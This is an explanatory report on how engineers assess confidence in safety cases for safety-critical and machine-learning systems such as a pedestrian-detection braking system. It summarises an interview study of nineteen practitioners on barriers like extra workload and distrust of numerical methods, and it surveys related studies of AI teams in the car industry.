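# Barriers to confidence assessment of safety-critical AI: the additional work and why practitioners avoid formal methods

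## What confidence assessment is and what it asks of an engineering team

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure its users or the public, or damage the environment. Examples include railway signals, aircraft flight controls and the software of driverless cars. Engineers who build such systems often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers security and other properties. Because no system is free of risk, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adopts a definition of "acceptably safe" in which the risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting.

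Confidence assessment is the further step of judging how far engineers should believe the argument. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, defines it as any method or activity for determining whether the claims of a case have enough support for engineers to treat them as true. This includes both calculations and a colleague's careful reading.

### One small safety case

Suppose a carmaker has built a system that detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, then brakes when the car is about to hit one. A very small safety case for it could have one top claim, three lower claims and four evidence items.

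| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Top claim: the system, running model version 1, is acceptably safe on rural roads in daylight | Claims A, B and C |
| Claim A: it detects pedestrians in time to brake | Item 1: detection results on a set of test images. Item 2: braking trials with dummies on a test track |
| Claim B: it does not brake when no pedestrian is there | Item 3: a log of false alarms from test drives |
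| Claim C: it switches off and warns the driver in conditions outside its design, such as fog | Item 4: tests of the monitor that checks the camera image |

An evidence item is a test result, analysis or document at the bottom of the argument. An argument step is the inference from one or more evidence items or lower claims to the claim they support. The example has four steps: from items 1 and 2 to claim A, from item 3 to claim B, from item 4 to claim C, and from the three lower claims to the top claim.

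The example is invented but based on a real safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator and that, they stress, nobody should ever put in a real vehicle. They identified two hazards, which claims A and B mirror, and set a target for each. The first is that the network misses a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. The second is that the car brakes for a "ghost", which the driver has no chance to counteract. The targets allow the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to make false detections at a rate of at most 0.1% per image within 80 metres. Although SMIRK only had to handle a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions, its safety case included 34 separate artifacts, including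 requirements, data sets and test results.

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt some part of the argument, which the team must answer or openly accept. Some defeaters challenge a claim directly. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked van may appear too late for any braking to help, in which case claim A is false as it stands. Others concern an evidence item, such as the possibility that the test images behind item 1 contain too few people pushing bicycles. In 2018 an automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Diemert recounts that the vehicle's perception system detected an object several seconds before the crash but did not correctly classify it as a pedestrian. A defeater can also challenge an argument step. Claims A, B and C could all be true and the car still be dangerous, because none of them covers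 brakes that fail to respond to the system's command.

### What the assessment adds to a finished argument

Every claim in a finished safety case has support, but someone must still judge whether that support is good enough, even when it is a clean measurement. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives the example of a machine-learning component that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The sample is large enough that the statistical uncertainty is tiny. The paper still adds uncertainty to the figure by hand, to account for factors such as insufficient knowledge of the quality of the test data. Calculations on the 2,440 cones could not have revealed that problem, so somebody had to ask where the images came from.

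A safety case can also be complete but worthless. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when one crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing its crew. The accident investigation, which Diemert quotes, found "a widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'", so writing the case had become largely paperwork. One purpose of confidence assessment is to counter this confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever agrees with what one already believes.

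Teams assess confidence mainly between building the argument and releasing the system, though in practice they return to improve the argument or run another test when nobody can answer a doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, distinguish two groups of assessors. The developers have to satisfy themselves about every part of the case. The evaluators, who decide on deployment or advise those who do, need not repeat all that work, but they must understand why the system is supposed to be safe and investigate the parts that worry them. Bloomfield and Rushby want the evaluators to finish with a written "sentencing statement" that records their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. In the car industry, this evaluation may have several layers, with peers reviewing first and independent assessors afterwards.

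Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes its own version of confidence assessment, the Case Credibility Assessment, in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). It examines the credibility of the argument from the top down and of the evidence from the bottom up, then checks the credibility of the implementation. The results inform a decision about a particular release in a particular place. Waymo (2025) lists twelve readiness criteria that guide deployment approval and feed into the safety case, and it gives a steering committee and a safety board a role in the process. Waymo also reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited how it manages and assesses its safety case (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). By Waymo's description, the audit covered policies and whether staff follow them, so it was not an independent judgement of the cars'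 safety.

For the pedestrian detector, the decision would be whether to sell cars with model version 1 and, later, whether to leave the system switched on. To support that decision, someone must judge each of the four evidence items and four argument steps. Eight judgements are manageable, but real cases, according to Diemert, can contain thousands of elements, and the people able to judge them are often the engineers needed to finish the product. The team also has to decide how much confidence is enough, since otherwise it could keep looking for doubts indefinitely.

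### Two other numbers that go by similar names

A neural network that detects objects usually attaches a confidence score to each of its outputs. Borg and colleagues explain that the type of network in SMIRK divides the image into a grid, and each cell proposes boxes that may contain an object, each with a score. A score of 0.9 applies to one box in one image. The network computes it while the car is moving, without reference to the test track, the false-alarm log or the safety case, and it can give a high score to a road sign. Confidence in claim A concerns the system's behaviour across all the roads and pedestrians that the claim covers, and people reach it by weighing evidence. The scores may form part of that evidence if the team has checked how often high-scoring boxes are wrong.

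The probability of an accident is easy to confuse with confidence, because a safety case may contain both. Suppose a safety case claims that the system fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in its path. That figure describes what happens on the road, while confidence is how sure the engineers are that the figure is right. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) complained in *Confidence* that safety engineering had long neglected confidence.

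They also showed how much doubt can matter. Let *y* be the claimed limit on the failure probability and *x* the expert's probability that the claim is false. If the expert gives only those two numbers, the most pessimistic belief consistent with them is that the system fails every time with probability *x* and otherwise only just meets the limit. The probability of failure on the next occasion is therefore at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. With a claim of 1 in 1,000 and 99% confidence, this comes to 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1%, eleven times the figure claimed. Few experts hold beliefs that extreme, but milder doubts also raise the expected failure probability. When Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to assess a safety function from a nuclear case study, three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that the failure probability was below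 1 in 100, yet the average implied by their answers was about 1 in 100.

Even specialists commonly confuse confidence with failure rate. If a numerical method returns a confidence of 0.96 in the top claim, that number expresses how strongly somebody believes the claim. It does not mean that the system will fail 4 times in 100. Diemert reports seeing several accomplished practitioners read such a result as a failure rate, and admits to the same first reaction.

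### The families of methods

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) sorts the published methods into qualitative, quantitative and mixed. The simplest qualitative method is review, in which a colleague or an independent assessor reads the case and raises objections. Some reviews follow a set procedure. In Holloway and Wasson's iTest, for example, the reviewer breaks the argument into steps and judges whether the premises and reasoning of each step are acceptable.

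Checklists let reviewers ask the same questions about every case. One published set, by Chowdhury and colleagues, covers both form, such as whether a reader can trace each evidence item to its source document, and content, such as the quality of the hazard analysis.

In methods based on defeaters, the team looks for ways the case could be wrong and records each doubt in the argument with its answer. Doubts that nobody can resolve also stay in the argument, where the decision-maker can see them.

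Other teams write a separate confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues proposed keeping the main argument short and attaching confidence arguments to chosen points in it. In the pedestrian example, the link between item 1 and claim A could have its own short argument that the test images are trustworthy and resemble the roads where people will drive.

Numerical methods assign values to evidence items and argument steps, then use them to calculate a value for the top claim. The Bayesian network method uses probabilities throughout. The Dempster-Shafer method and subjective logic represent belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. Subjective logic can also calculate these values from counts, such as the numbers of cones found and missed.

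Mixed methods combine verbal judgement with calculation. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, engineers must first build a logically sound argument, then examine doubts about it, and may add probabilities. Diemert's method, Certus, lets engineers express belief in phrases such as "very high" and calculates with those phrases.

The families reflect a disagreement about whether confidence can be expressed as a number. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2007 that nobody can assess risk properly without quantifying confidence. Fifteen years later, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that no single measurement can represent it, and they apply probabilities only to arguments that have already been judged sound. The later position is more cautious, and in practice it prevents a number from hiding a broken step in the argument.

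### Two meanings of "formal methods"

Some engineers who say they avoid formal methods mean formalised ways of assessing confidence, with defined procedures and usually numbers. Most software engineers would take the term to mean formal verification, which is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program or model meets a written specification.

Formal verification and confidence assessment do different jobs in a safety case. In the pedestrian system, a team could use formal verification to prove that the braking software always issues a brake command once the network reports a pedestrian at close range. The proof would become a fifth evidence item and answer part of the defeater about brakes that do not respond. Confidence assessment would still have to address other questions, such as whether the specification required the right behavior and whether the brakes themselves work.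 One tool can also involve both. Diemert specified the rules of Certus in Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, so that every Certus expression has one exact meaning.

This report covers both numerical confidence methods and formal verification, which practitioners avoid for partly different reasons. Either can require more time and skill than a project has. Distrust of the resulting number applies mainly to numerical methods. Formal verification becomes difficult when nobody can write down what the software is supposed to do.

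### Why machine learning makes the question harder

Engineers cannot write a complete specification for a pedestrian detector, because no formula separates images that contain a pedestrian from those that do not. They train a network on labelled examples instead. The National Academies conclude that the data are, in effect, the specification, and that it will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the network responding sensibly to inputs its examples do not cover. Existing proof techniques can certify that certain small changes to an image will not alter a network's output, but they do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

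Much therefore depends on the step from item 1 to claim A. Good test results support the claim only if the test images resemble the road and the network succeeds on them for the right reasons. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat background snow as evidence of a bear. A pedestrian detector that relied on a similar cue could pass every test whose images contained it. Engineers also can't easily rule this out by inspecting the network. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that an attempt to write the case after the system already exists may fail for machine learning, because such systems lack the design structure from which engineers would normally draw reasons for belief.

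Claim C is also open to doubt, because a monitor that recognises fog may itself be a learned component, and the fog that hides a pedestrian from the detector may also mislead the monitor. Items 1 and 4 would then share a weakness, and a reader who counted them as independent support would be overconfident. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions against combining evidence without accounting for common causes of failure.

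Engineers must also revisit the assessment when the system changes. Cars keep encountering things on the road that were absent from the training data, and the National Academies consider it a requirement for systems in such open environments that developers continually collect new examples and retrain. Suppose the carmaker retrains its network to recognise people on electric scooters, producing model version 2. Items 1, 2 and 3 describe the behaviour of version 1. The new network may be better with scooters and slightly worse with children, and the old test results could not show this. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that the top claim name the system and model versions, and that the case state which changes require new validation. If the carmaker retrains every month, the engineers must decide each time which of their eight judgements still hold.

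## Interviews with nineteen practitioners about confidence assessment

Outsiders rarely see how engineers judge a safety case, because the documents often contain trade secrets or admissions of remaining risk and few companies are willing to publish them. Diemert and colleagues at the University of Victoria in Canada therefore interviewed engineers. They released the study as a preprint in November 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. Diemert believes it is the first study of how practitioners use confidence assessment. Diemert's dissertation adds a later round of questions by email.

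The study covers safety engineering in general, and none of the interview questions mentioned AI. Nine of the nineteen participants had worked in the car industry, a category that included autonomous vehicles, but the researchers did not report their answers separately. The participants' comments on workload or guidance therefore apply to AI systems only by inference.

### How the researchers collected and sorted the answers

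The researchers sent 29 invitations, mostly within their own professional networks, to people with industrial experience of safety cases or other assurance cases. Twenty-five expressed interest, but four did not meet the entry conditions and two dropped out before being interviewed. The remaining 19 had an average of 23 years of professional experience and 16 years in assurance. Sixteen had reviewed assurance cases and 14 had written them. Thirteen were in North America, four in the United Kingdom and two elsewhere in Europe.

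The same interviewer asked every participant the same eleven questions and continued the conversation when a topic seemed worth pursuing. One question was which barriers to confidence assessment participants had experienced or thought existed. The answers therefore include both barriers that people had met in real projects and barriers they only expected.

Two analysts then read the transcripts separately and gave each passage one to three labels, such as "more work" or "subjective". To measure agreement, they divided the number of labels they shared by the number of different labels they used between them. If one analyst chose A, B and C and the other chose B and D, they agreed on one label out of four, or 25%. On the detailed labels, Diemert and colleagues report average agreement of 57% before the analysts discussed their differences and 97% afterwards. Diemert's dissertation, which includes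 the email replies, gives 58% before the discussion. It also reports that Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.50 to 0.96.

The earlier figures are a better guide to how clear-cut the labels are, since the later ones mainly show that two colleagues could settle their disagreements by talking. The earlier figures suggest that a difference of one or two participants between barriers means very little.

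The researchers also checked whether they had interviewed enough people. The analysts had used 60% of their final set of labels after three interviews, 90% after eleven, and all of them after eighteen. A twentieth interview with someone in the same professional circles would probably not have produced a new barrier. This supports the list of barriers but not their ranking, because a convenience sample of 19 cannot show how common each complaint is among safety engineers in general. Diemert points out that it would be hard to get a better sample, because there is no register of people who write safety cases from which to draw one at random.

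The researchers required interviewees to have worked on a safety case, which excluded at least two volunteers with experience of high-risk systems. Engineers who had considered safety cases and decided against them might have named different barriers, or the same ones more forcefully.

### What practitioners do now

Every participant had used review, and on average each had used almost four methods. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, some based on published standards such as UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles. Five had checked step by step whether the lower claims in an argument justified the claim above them. Another five had considered who did the work, reasoning that a case by experienced people deserves more belief.

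Less common methods included separate confidence arguments, used by three participants, and ratios, such as the number of defeaters to the number of claims, also used by three. The Bayesian network method, the Dempster-Shafer method and Assurance 2.0 had each been used by two or fewer. The researchers withhold exact figures for groups that small to protect participants' identities.

Review was universal, but one participant said their organisation relied on peer review "probably more" than they were comfortable with. Participants who examined arguments step by step tended to contrast this with editorial review, which mostly catches typing errors. A team can therefore truthfully report that it reviewed its safety case even when nobody has tested the reasoning.

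Defeaters have spread faster than separate confidence arguments, although Diemert notes that separate confidence arguments have been in the research literature for at least as long. One explanation in the dissertation is that a team can add defeaters to its existing practice without adopting a new procedure. Another is that defeaters let engineers record doubts that the formal process left no room for. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) found that engineers who readily confirmed that a process was being followed would also bring up small worries when asked to think of an exception, worries they had never had occasion to report.

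The figure of 12 out of 19 may still be too high for the profession as a whole. Diemert has published with John Goodenough and Charles Weinstock, who helped introduce eliminative argumentation, the best-known method based on defeaters. A sample drawn from Diemert's contacts could easily include unusually many people who use this method.

### Opinions of numerical methods

Thirteen participants knew about numerical methods but had never used one on a real system. Two had used one, three did not know of any, and one person's answer was unclear. Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of these methods and one had a positive opinion. The others had no opinion or did not express one clearly.

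Hardly any of these opinions about numerical methods came from experience. Eleven of the 13 critics knew about the methods but had not used them on a real system. One had not known of them before the interview, and the analysts could not determine how familiar the last critic was with them. Of the two people who had used such a method, one gave the only favourable opinion and the other gave no clear verdict. Two users are far too few to show that experience with numerical methods makes people like them. The criticisms could still be right, since an engineer can foresee a difficult meeting with a regulator without having calculated a confidence value.

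The critics mainly complained that they did not trust the result. "A number with no basis in reality is worse than no number," one said. They worried that managers and regulators, who are used to relying on figures from engineers, might accept a poor one without reading the argument behind it.

Some participants objected that a few numbers cannot capture everything in a safety case. In the pedestrian example from the previous section, a low value for claim A could mean that the test images included too few bicycles or that the braking trials took place only on dry tarmac. Those problems need different remedies, and someone could not tell from the value alone which problem was present. Others did not know how to turn a test report into an input, especially when they were unsure what each input meant. One participant imagined having to defend to a regulator "86% confidence" that a system would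 not harm someone, and thought a verbal argument would be easier.

The favourable participant found that the Bayesian method made it easier for experts to give an assessment. Diemert interprets this to mean that experts respond more usefully to an existing estimate, even an inaccurate one, than to a blank form. An engineer who has no idea what probability to give claim A may still be able to explain why 0.95 is too high. Both participants who had used numerical methods had also used qualitative ones.

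Ten of the 19 practitioners answered the email questionnaire, which included a question about applying formal methods such as theorem provers to the safety argument itself, rather than using them to prove the software correct. At most two had tried this. Four thought it might be useful, three were uncertain or had mixed views, and the rest were negative or unclear. Those with reservations expected the argument to lose nuance when translated from English into logic, and to become harder for non-experts to follow. They also doubted that projects could find people skilled enough to write and review the proofs.

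### Knowing when to stop looking for doubts

Defeaters pose a separate difficulty, which participants called the missing stopping rule. The method doesn't show a team when its list of defeaters is complete. Someone assessing the pedestrian detector might start with the child behind the parked van, then add low sun, umbrellas, reflections in shop windows and people in carnival costumes, all of which are fair reasons to doubt claim A.

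Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, explain why the problem is hard to remove. When a safety case includes defeaters, its reader has to ask whether the team has found all the doubts, instead of whether the lower claims fully support the top claim. Answering that takes a further argument, for instance that experienced people searched for possible failures using a systematic procedure, and a reader can doubt that argument too. The paper concludes that some doubt almost always remains about real systems, and that the team should record it and show it to whoever decides on release.

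*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter standard from philosophy, under which engineers should be sure they have attended to every doubt and objection before they treat a belief in safety as justified. This describes the goal well, but a team with a release date still needs a way to tell how close it is to meeting that standard.

For conventional software, safety standards give some guidance on how much work is enough. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics and software, assigns software to one of several levels according to how critical it is and prescribes more demanding work at higher levels. For example, injecting faults during testing is recommended at the lowest level and highly recommended at the highest. A team can stop once it has finished the activities for its level. New kinds of system often lack such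 a list of activities, and three of the interviewed practitioners gave the absence of prescriptive guidance as a reason for writing an assurance case.

Diemert thinks practitioners' fondness for checklists reflects a wish for a clear end point, and argues that any new method should define one. Some existing methods implicitly do. A reviewer using iTest is finished after considering every prompt for every argument step, and a user of the Bayesian network method is finished after filling in every value. Knowing when the procedure is complete helps with planning, but a team can complete it without having thought of unusual cases such as the carnival costumes.

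Participants also disagreed about what to do with a defeater once the team had answered it. Some left it in the argument, because a reader who sees the doubt and its answer may believe the claim more firmly. Others had found that people unfamiliar with the approach treat every recorded doubt as a fault, even one marked as resolved. It can also be hard to decide whether to record a point as a doubt or a positive claim, because a small change of wording often turns one into the other.

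### The barriers and how they stop a team

Participants named 14 barriers in total, and each participant named about four and a half on average. The table shows how many people raised each barrier. A passing remark counts the same as a long complaint, so a barrier that few people raised could still be decisive on a particular project.

| Barrier | Participants |
|---|---|
| More work | 13 |
| Inadequate guidance or training | 12 |
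| Difficulty interpreting results | 10 |
| Doubt about the assessment itself | 9 |
| Subjectivity | 9 |
| Immature methods | 8 |
| Poor safety culture | 7 |
| Safety cases not adopted | 6 |
| Inconsistent terminology | 3 |
| Reassessment after a change | 2 or fewer |
| Missing tools | 2 or fewer |
| Assessment not required | 2 or fewer |
| Poor integration with the notations for safety cases | 2 or fewer |
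| Difficulty fitting assessment into project plans | 2 or fewer |

The extra work comes partly from the size of safety cases. According to Diemert, some numerical methods need two to four inputs for each element of a safety case. A real case with about 500 elements would need 1,000 to 2,000 numbers, each requiring someone's judgement. One participant spoke of having to put "many numbers all around". Methods without numbers can also take a lot of work. Another participant complained that asking people to examine every step of a well-developed argument becomes "quite labour intensive". Several participants said they would struggle to justify the extra effort against a project's schedule and budget. The researchers did not measure how many hours the work takes.

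A team that has time for confidence assessment may not know how to begin. One participant said of the competing methods, "I would like to know which one to use when." Others found published descriptions hard to follow, particularly when they relied on unfamiliar mathematics. An engineer who does not understand a calculation cannot explain its result to an assessor, and so has good reason not to present it. One participant noted that standard engineering degrees do not usually cover safety cases or their assessment. Another blamed standards that require a safety case without explaining how to assess confidence in it. Since 12 of the 19 gave compliance with standards, regulations or contracts as a reason for preparing safety cases, gaps in the standards probably affect their work more than gaps in the research literature.

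A team that completes a numerical assessment still has to interpret the score. Diemert gives the example of a confidence score that rises from 0.82 to 0.87 after further work. Unless somebody has decided in advance what score is high enough for release, the team cannot use either score to decide whether to release the system, or tell whether the additional work was worthwhile.

The score also depends on who supplies the inputs. One expert may give great weight to a mathematical proof about the software, while another prefers tests. If their numbers are very different, one participant asked, "then who do we trust?" Verbal reviews have the same weakness, but it is harder to see because two reviewers can approve an argument for different reasons. Diemert accepts that confidence will always be partly subjective and asks only that methods limit this subjectivity.

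Nine participants asked how they could know that the assessment itself was trustworthy, a question the researchers call "confidence in confidence". For defeaters, the problem is again largely the lack of a rule for when to stop looking for them. For numerical methods, the question is whether the calculation gives a sensible answer from sensible inputs, and eight people thought the methods too immature for decisions about critical systems. Diemert largely agrees and calls for more evidence from both real and artificial settings, as Graydon and Holloway at NASA did earlier.

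Other barriers are organisational. A confidence assessment may reveal problems that cost money to fix, so a company that regards safety work "as a hindrance rather than a benefit" has little reason to commission one. Some companies and industries do not write safety cases, so they have nothing to assess. Six participants mentioned this obstacle, which is probably larger outside the sample because everyone interviewed had worked on a safety case. A smaller barrier is that terminology differs between methods, so an engineer who has learned one must learn a new vocabulary to try another.

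Reassessment after a change was one of five barriers that only one or two people raised, but it deserves more attention for AI than its position in the table suggests. A railway signalling system may stay the same for years, whereas a carmaker that retrains its pedestrian detector every month has to reassess it every month. This barrier might have ranked much higher if the researchers had interviewed only teams that maintain machine-learning systems.

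Confidence assessment is hard to time within a project plan. An assessment made too early reveals little because most of the evidence does not exist yet, while one left until the end may uncover more problems than the team can deal with before release. The complaints about tools and notations are that mature software for the job is scarce and that the methods are not built into the diagrams engineers already use to draw their arguments. Few people mentioned the last of the five barriers, that industry standards and practices do not require an assessment, perhaps because it is so familiar.

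### Why engineers avoid something they value

The same participants strongly favoured confidence assessment. Seventeen said it had a positive effect on their projects, though three also remembered projects where the effect was negative. When asked how important a dedicated assessment should be in future, eight said it should be mandatory, eight recommended it, one called it optional, and nobody wanted to discourage it.

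One participant called a team's first use of defeaters "remarkable" because the team discovered "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously". This is one person's recollection, and the remark does not indicate how serious the problems were. Even so, it is the most concrete benefit any participant reported, and the method involves no calculation.

The two sets of answers seem to contradict each other largely because they concern different methods. The question about positive effects covered any method, technique or activity, which for nearly everyone meant review, defeaters and checklists. The negative opinions were about numerical methods. Practitioners mostly use methods they value rather than ones they distrust, so their support for mandatory assessment is weak evidence that they want a calculated score.

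The more systematic qualitative methods are also rare. Only five participants had examined arguments step by step, although several more had reason to be uneasy about ordinary review. These methods are probably rare mainly because of the work involved. The hours come out of the current project's budget, but managers cannot include the benefit in a plan, because it is a problem found early or an accident that never happens.

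The simpler methods also suit the way participants used the results. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with others, such as the managers of their own organisation, while only six had used them in a decision to deploy a system. Someone who has never studied confidence assessment can easily discuss a list of unanswered doubts, but would need the method explained before discussing a score of 0.82.

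Many participants who chose "recommended" or "optional" said they would have chosen "mandatory" if minimum criteria or widely recognised methods had existed. Apart from review, they saw no method established enough to require of everyone. But a method is unlikely to become established while standards leave it out, because engineers who write safety cases largely to comply with a standard are unlikely to spend time on it.

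### Five recommendations for researchers

Diemert and colleagues end with five recommendations for researchers who develop these methods: connect, crystallize, communicate, confirm and curate. Connecting a method means tying it to established practice. The interviews suggest starting with review and defeaters, since a team that already holds reviews can add a few questions to them more easily than introduce a separate calculation.

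Crystallizing a method means settling the details of how to apply it, so that an engineer does not have to guess which cases it suits, what each input represents or when the work is finished. In the dissertation, Diemert makes two of these points formal requirements: a method must state the conditions for using it and the criteria for stopping.

The researchers use "communicate" to mean that methods should help a team explain its confidence to stakeholders. This is already the most common use of the results. Diemert wants methods to produce results that non-experts can interpret, and suggests that guidance should address those readers as well as the engineers who carry out the assessment. Curating means collecting such guidance and making it accessible.

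Confirming a method means showing that it is trustworthy. This responds most directly to the critics of numerical methods, and it is the hardest of the five to carry out. A clearer manual could help an engineer choose inputs for the Bayesian network method within a year or two, but it would not show that the resulting confidence value can be trusted.

None of the five recommendations explicitly addresses effort, although extra work was the participants' most common complaint. Connecting a method to existing reviews should reduce the effort somewhat. Diemert later added a requirement that the effort be as low as reasonably practicable in ordinary use, for example by supplying sensible default values so that engineers change only those they disagree with. Defaults would save time, but they could let a team obtain a score without considering most of its inputs. Diemert also argues that advocates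 of these methods must show that the additional effort brings a proportionate benefit. The interviews could not settle whether it does, because they recorded opinions about effort and benefit rather than measuring them.

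## Surveys of workload, skills and AI teams in safety engineering

The nineteen practitioners in the previous section came mostly from the researchers' own professional networks, so their complaints would be stronger evidence if engineers in other samples had made the same ones. Diemert and colleagues reviewed five earlier studies, the oldest from 2008, which deal mainly with writing, using and updating safety cases. These studies are still relevant to confidence assessment, because a team that struggles to finish its safety case has little time left to judge it. More recently, other researchers have interviewed people who build AI systems, including systems for cars.

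### Safety engineering in general

Törner and Öhman (2008) interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish carmakers for *Automotive Safety Case*, three years before the first edition of ISO 26262 required safety cases for electronics and software in cars. The engineers saw many reasons to introduce safety cases, but expected them to add work without replacing any existing tasks. They also doubted whether staff had the competence to write one, and worried that suppliers would withhold technical details to protect their intellectual property. These were predictions, because the industry had not yet adopted safety cases.

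Ten years later, people with experience of safety cases raised similar problems. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, including software developers, safety analysts and two assessors from a US federal agency. They then sent the nine a questionnaire asking them to rate seven challenges from 1 to 5. The size of safety cases ranked first, followed by keeping up with changes to the software and the special skills needed to write a convincing argument. Uncertainty and confidence ranked fifth and incomplete information last, though all seven averaged above 3. The ranking probably comes from only seven people, because the paper's averages for the benefits of safety cases, such as 3.86 and 3.14, are possible with seven replies but not with nine.

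The participants' comments on skills help explain why guidance remains scarce. They found safety case diagrams easy to read but hard to write well. Writing them takes experience, which newcomers struggle to gain because companies in sensitive industries rarely share real examples.

*Survey on safety evidence change impact analysis in practice*, by de la Vara and colleagues, draws on 97 valid responses from 28 countries about how engineers recheck safety evidence after a system changes. *System Safety Practice* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) reports that the survey found too little tool support for this work. It also summarises interviews by Borg and others with 14 practitioners on the same task, who felt overwhelmed by the amount of information and found it hard to trust or update earlier analyses.

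The work is difficult partly because many companies do not record which parts of the safety case depend on which parts of the product. For *The many faces of safety cases*, Stålhane and Myklebust (2023) interviewed 35 experts at 17 companies, none of which developed AI systems. Only eight companies kept such records. Without them, an engineer who replaces a brake controller may have to read the whole safety case to find the claims affected. Thirteen companies wanted to start the safety case as early as possible, but only three developed it continuously alongside the product.

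In the same interviews, only five of the 17 companies said that a good safety case takes a lot of time to write, whereas 13 of Diemert's 19 participants named extra work as a barrier. The gap may reflect differences in the questions and the participants. Diemert's interviewer asked directly about barriers to an additional activity, while Stålhane and Myklebust covered the preparation of safety cases more broadly and appear to have counted the companies that mentioned time. Their experts included more than 15 assessors but nobody doing practical work on a critical system, such as a software developer, so the people who supply much of the information were missing. Still, Stålhane and Myklebust write that engineers often see the safety case as bureaucracy that takes effort away from "real engineering work".

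The studies agree more closely on why companies write safety cases. Ten of the 17 companies said they needed to show that they had followed standards and regulations. Diemert and colleagues summarise a 2022 survey of 31 practitioners by Almendra and colleagues, which also found that regulations and organisational rules lead companies to write safety cases. These findings support the earlier suggestion that engineers will rarely add a confidence assessment unless a standard requires it.

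Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 safety practitioners, who generally agreed that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and on what people remember from earlier projects, and that safety is occasionally a question of costs and benefits. In 2012, Nair and colleagues surveyed 52 practitioners about how they manage safety evidence. According to Diemert and colleagues, those practitioners considered assessing confidence important but difficult. These results show that a numerical method has to compete with the established habit of relying on expert opinion, which takes almost no extra work. They don't show that this habit works badly.

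### Time and change in teams that build AI

Two recent interview studies concern AI in cars. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, draws on interviews with 12 people about ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and with six more about the remedies the thesis proposes. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people at 13 companies and three research institutes about perception systems, the sensors and software a car uses to detect its surroundings.

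Two other studies cover AI more widely. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed fourteen people in the European Union, many of them in banking and auditing, about keeping data good enough to meet both engineering and legal requirements. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. Neither study is about safety cases, so their findings apply to safety cases only where the tasks are similar, such as recording where data came from or what a team has tested.

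Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld found that some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800 but that their companies had no formal way of following it. They suggest that the new specification discourages companies because its requirements will change, and anyone who complies now will have to redo some of the work. Participants with experience of the older ISO 26262 complained that documents and independent reviews take much longer than a quick change to the code. Teams therefore tend to leave the documents until the end, and one participant accused companies of claiming compliance without doing everything the standard requires. That is a single opinion, and the complaint applies to ordinary software as much as to AI.

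Assembling the evidence also takes time. One of the safety engineers in the thesis said that evidence is scattered and that people collect it by hand to build a safety case. A data scientist at a bank told Wang and Groth about spending weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained technical work in plain language. This is the most specific statement about time in any of these studies, but it comes from one person in another industry.

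With AI, the documents also go out of date faster. Saeeda and Abraham use the term "requirements debt" for incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that cause more work later. Suppose the carmaker in the pedestrian example retrains its network to predict where a pedestrian will walk next. If nobody writes down how accurate the prediction must be, the testers have no target and the safety case doesn't cover it. Hardware changes can also make documents outdated. If the carmaker switches to a camera with a wider field of view, engineers may have to recalibrate the software that combines its images with other sensor data, and the test results in item 1 would still describe the old camera.

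The interviews support only part of this account. Several quotations show that requirements change quickly, but not that a team skipped or postponed the tests that should have followed. For example, Saeeda and Abraham connect a remark that software is becoming "the key differentiator" between cars to a validation backlog, although the speaker did not mention one. The mechanism is plausible and fits the complaints in the thesis, where one participant thought it made no sense to produce a safety case for each of thousands of software updates. How often such backlogs occur is unknown.

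### Missing information from suppliers and data teams

The engineers in 2008 worried about suppliers who would not share what they knew. Wang and Groth describe a different problem, in which nobody has the information. In large organisations, data often pass through several teams before reaching the modelling team. The earlier teams "don't always know what actually matters for the model", as one participant put it, so they cannot choose the right checks. The modelling team may not know who checked what.

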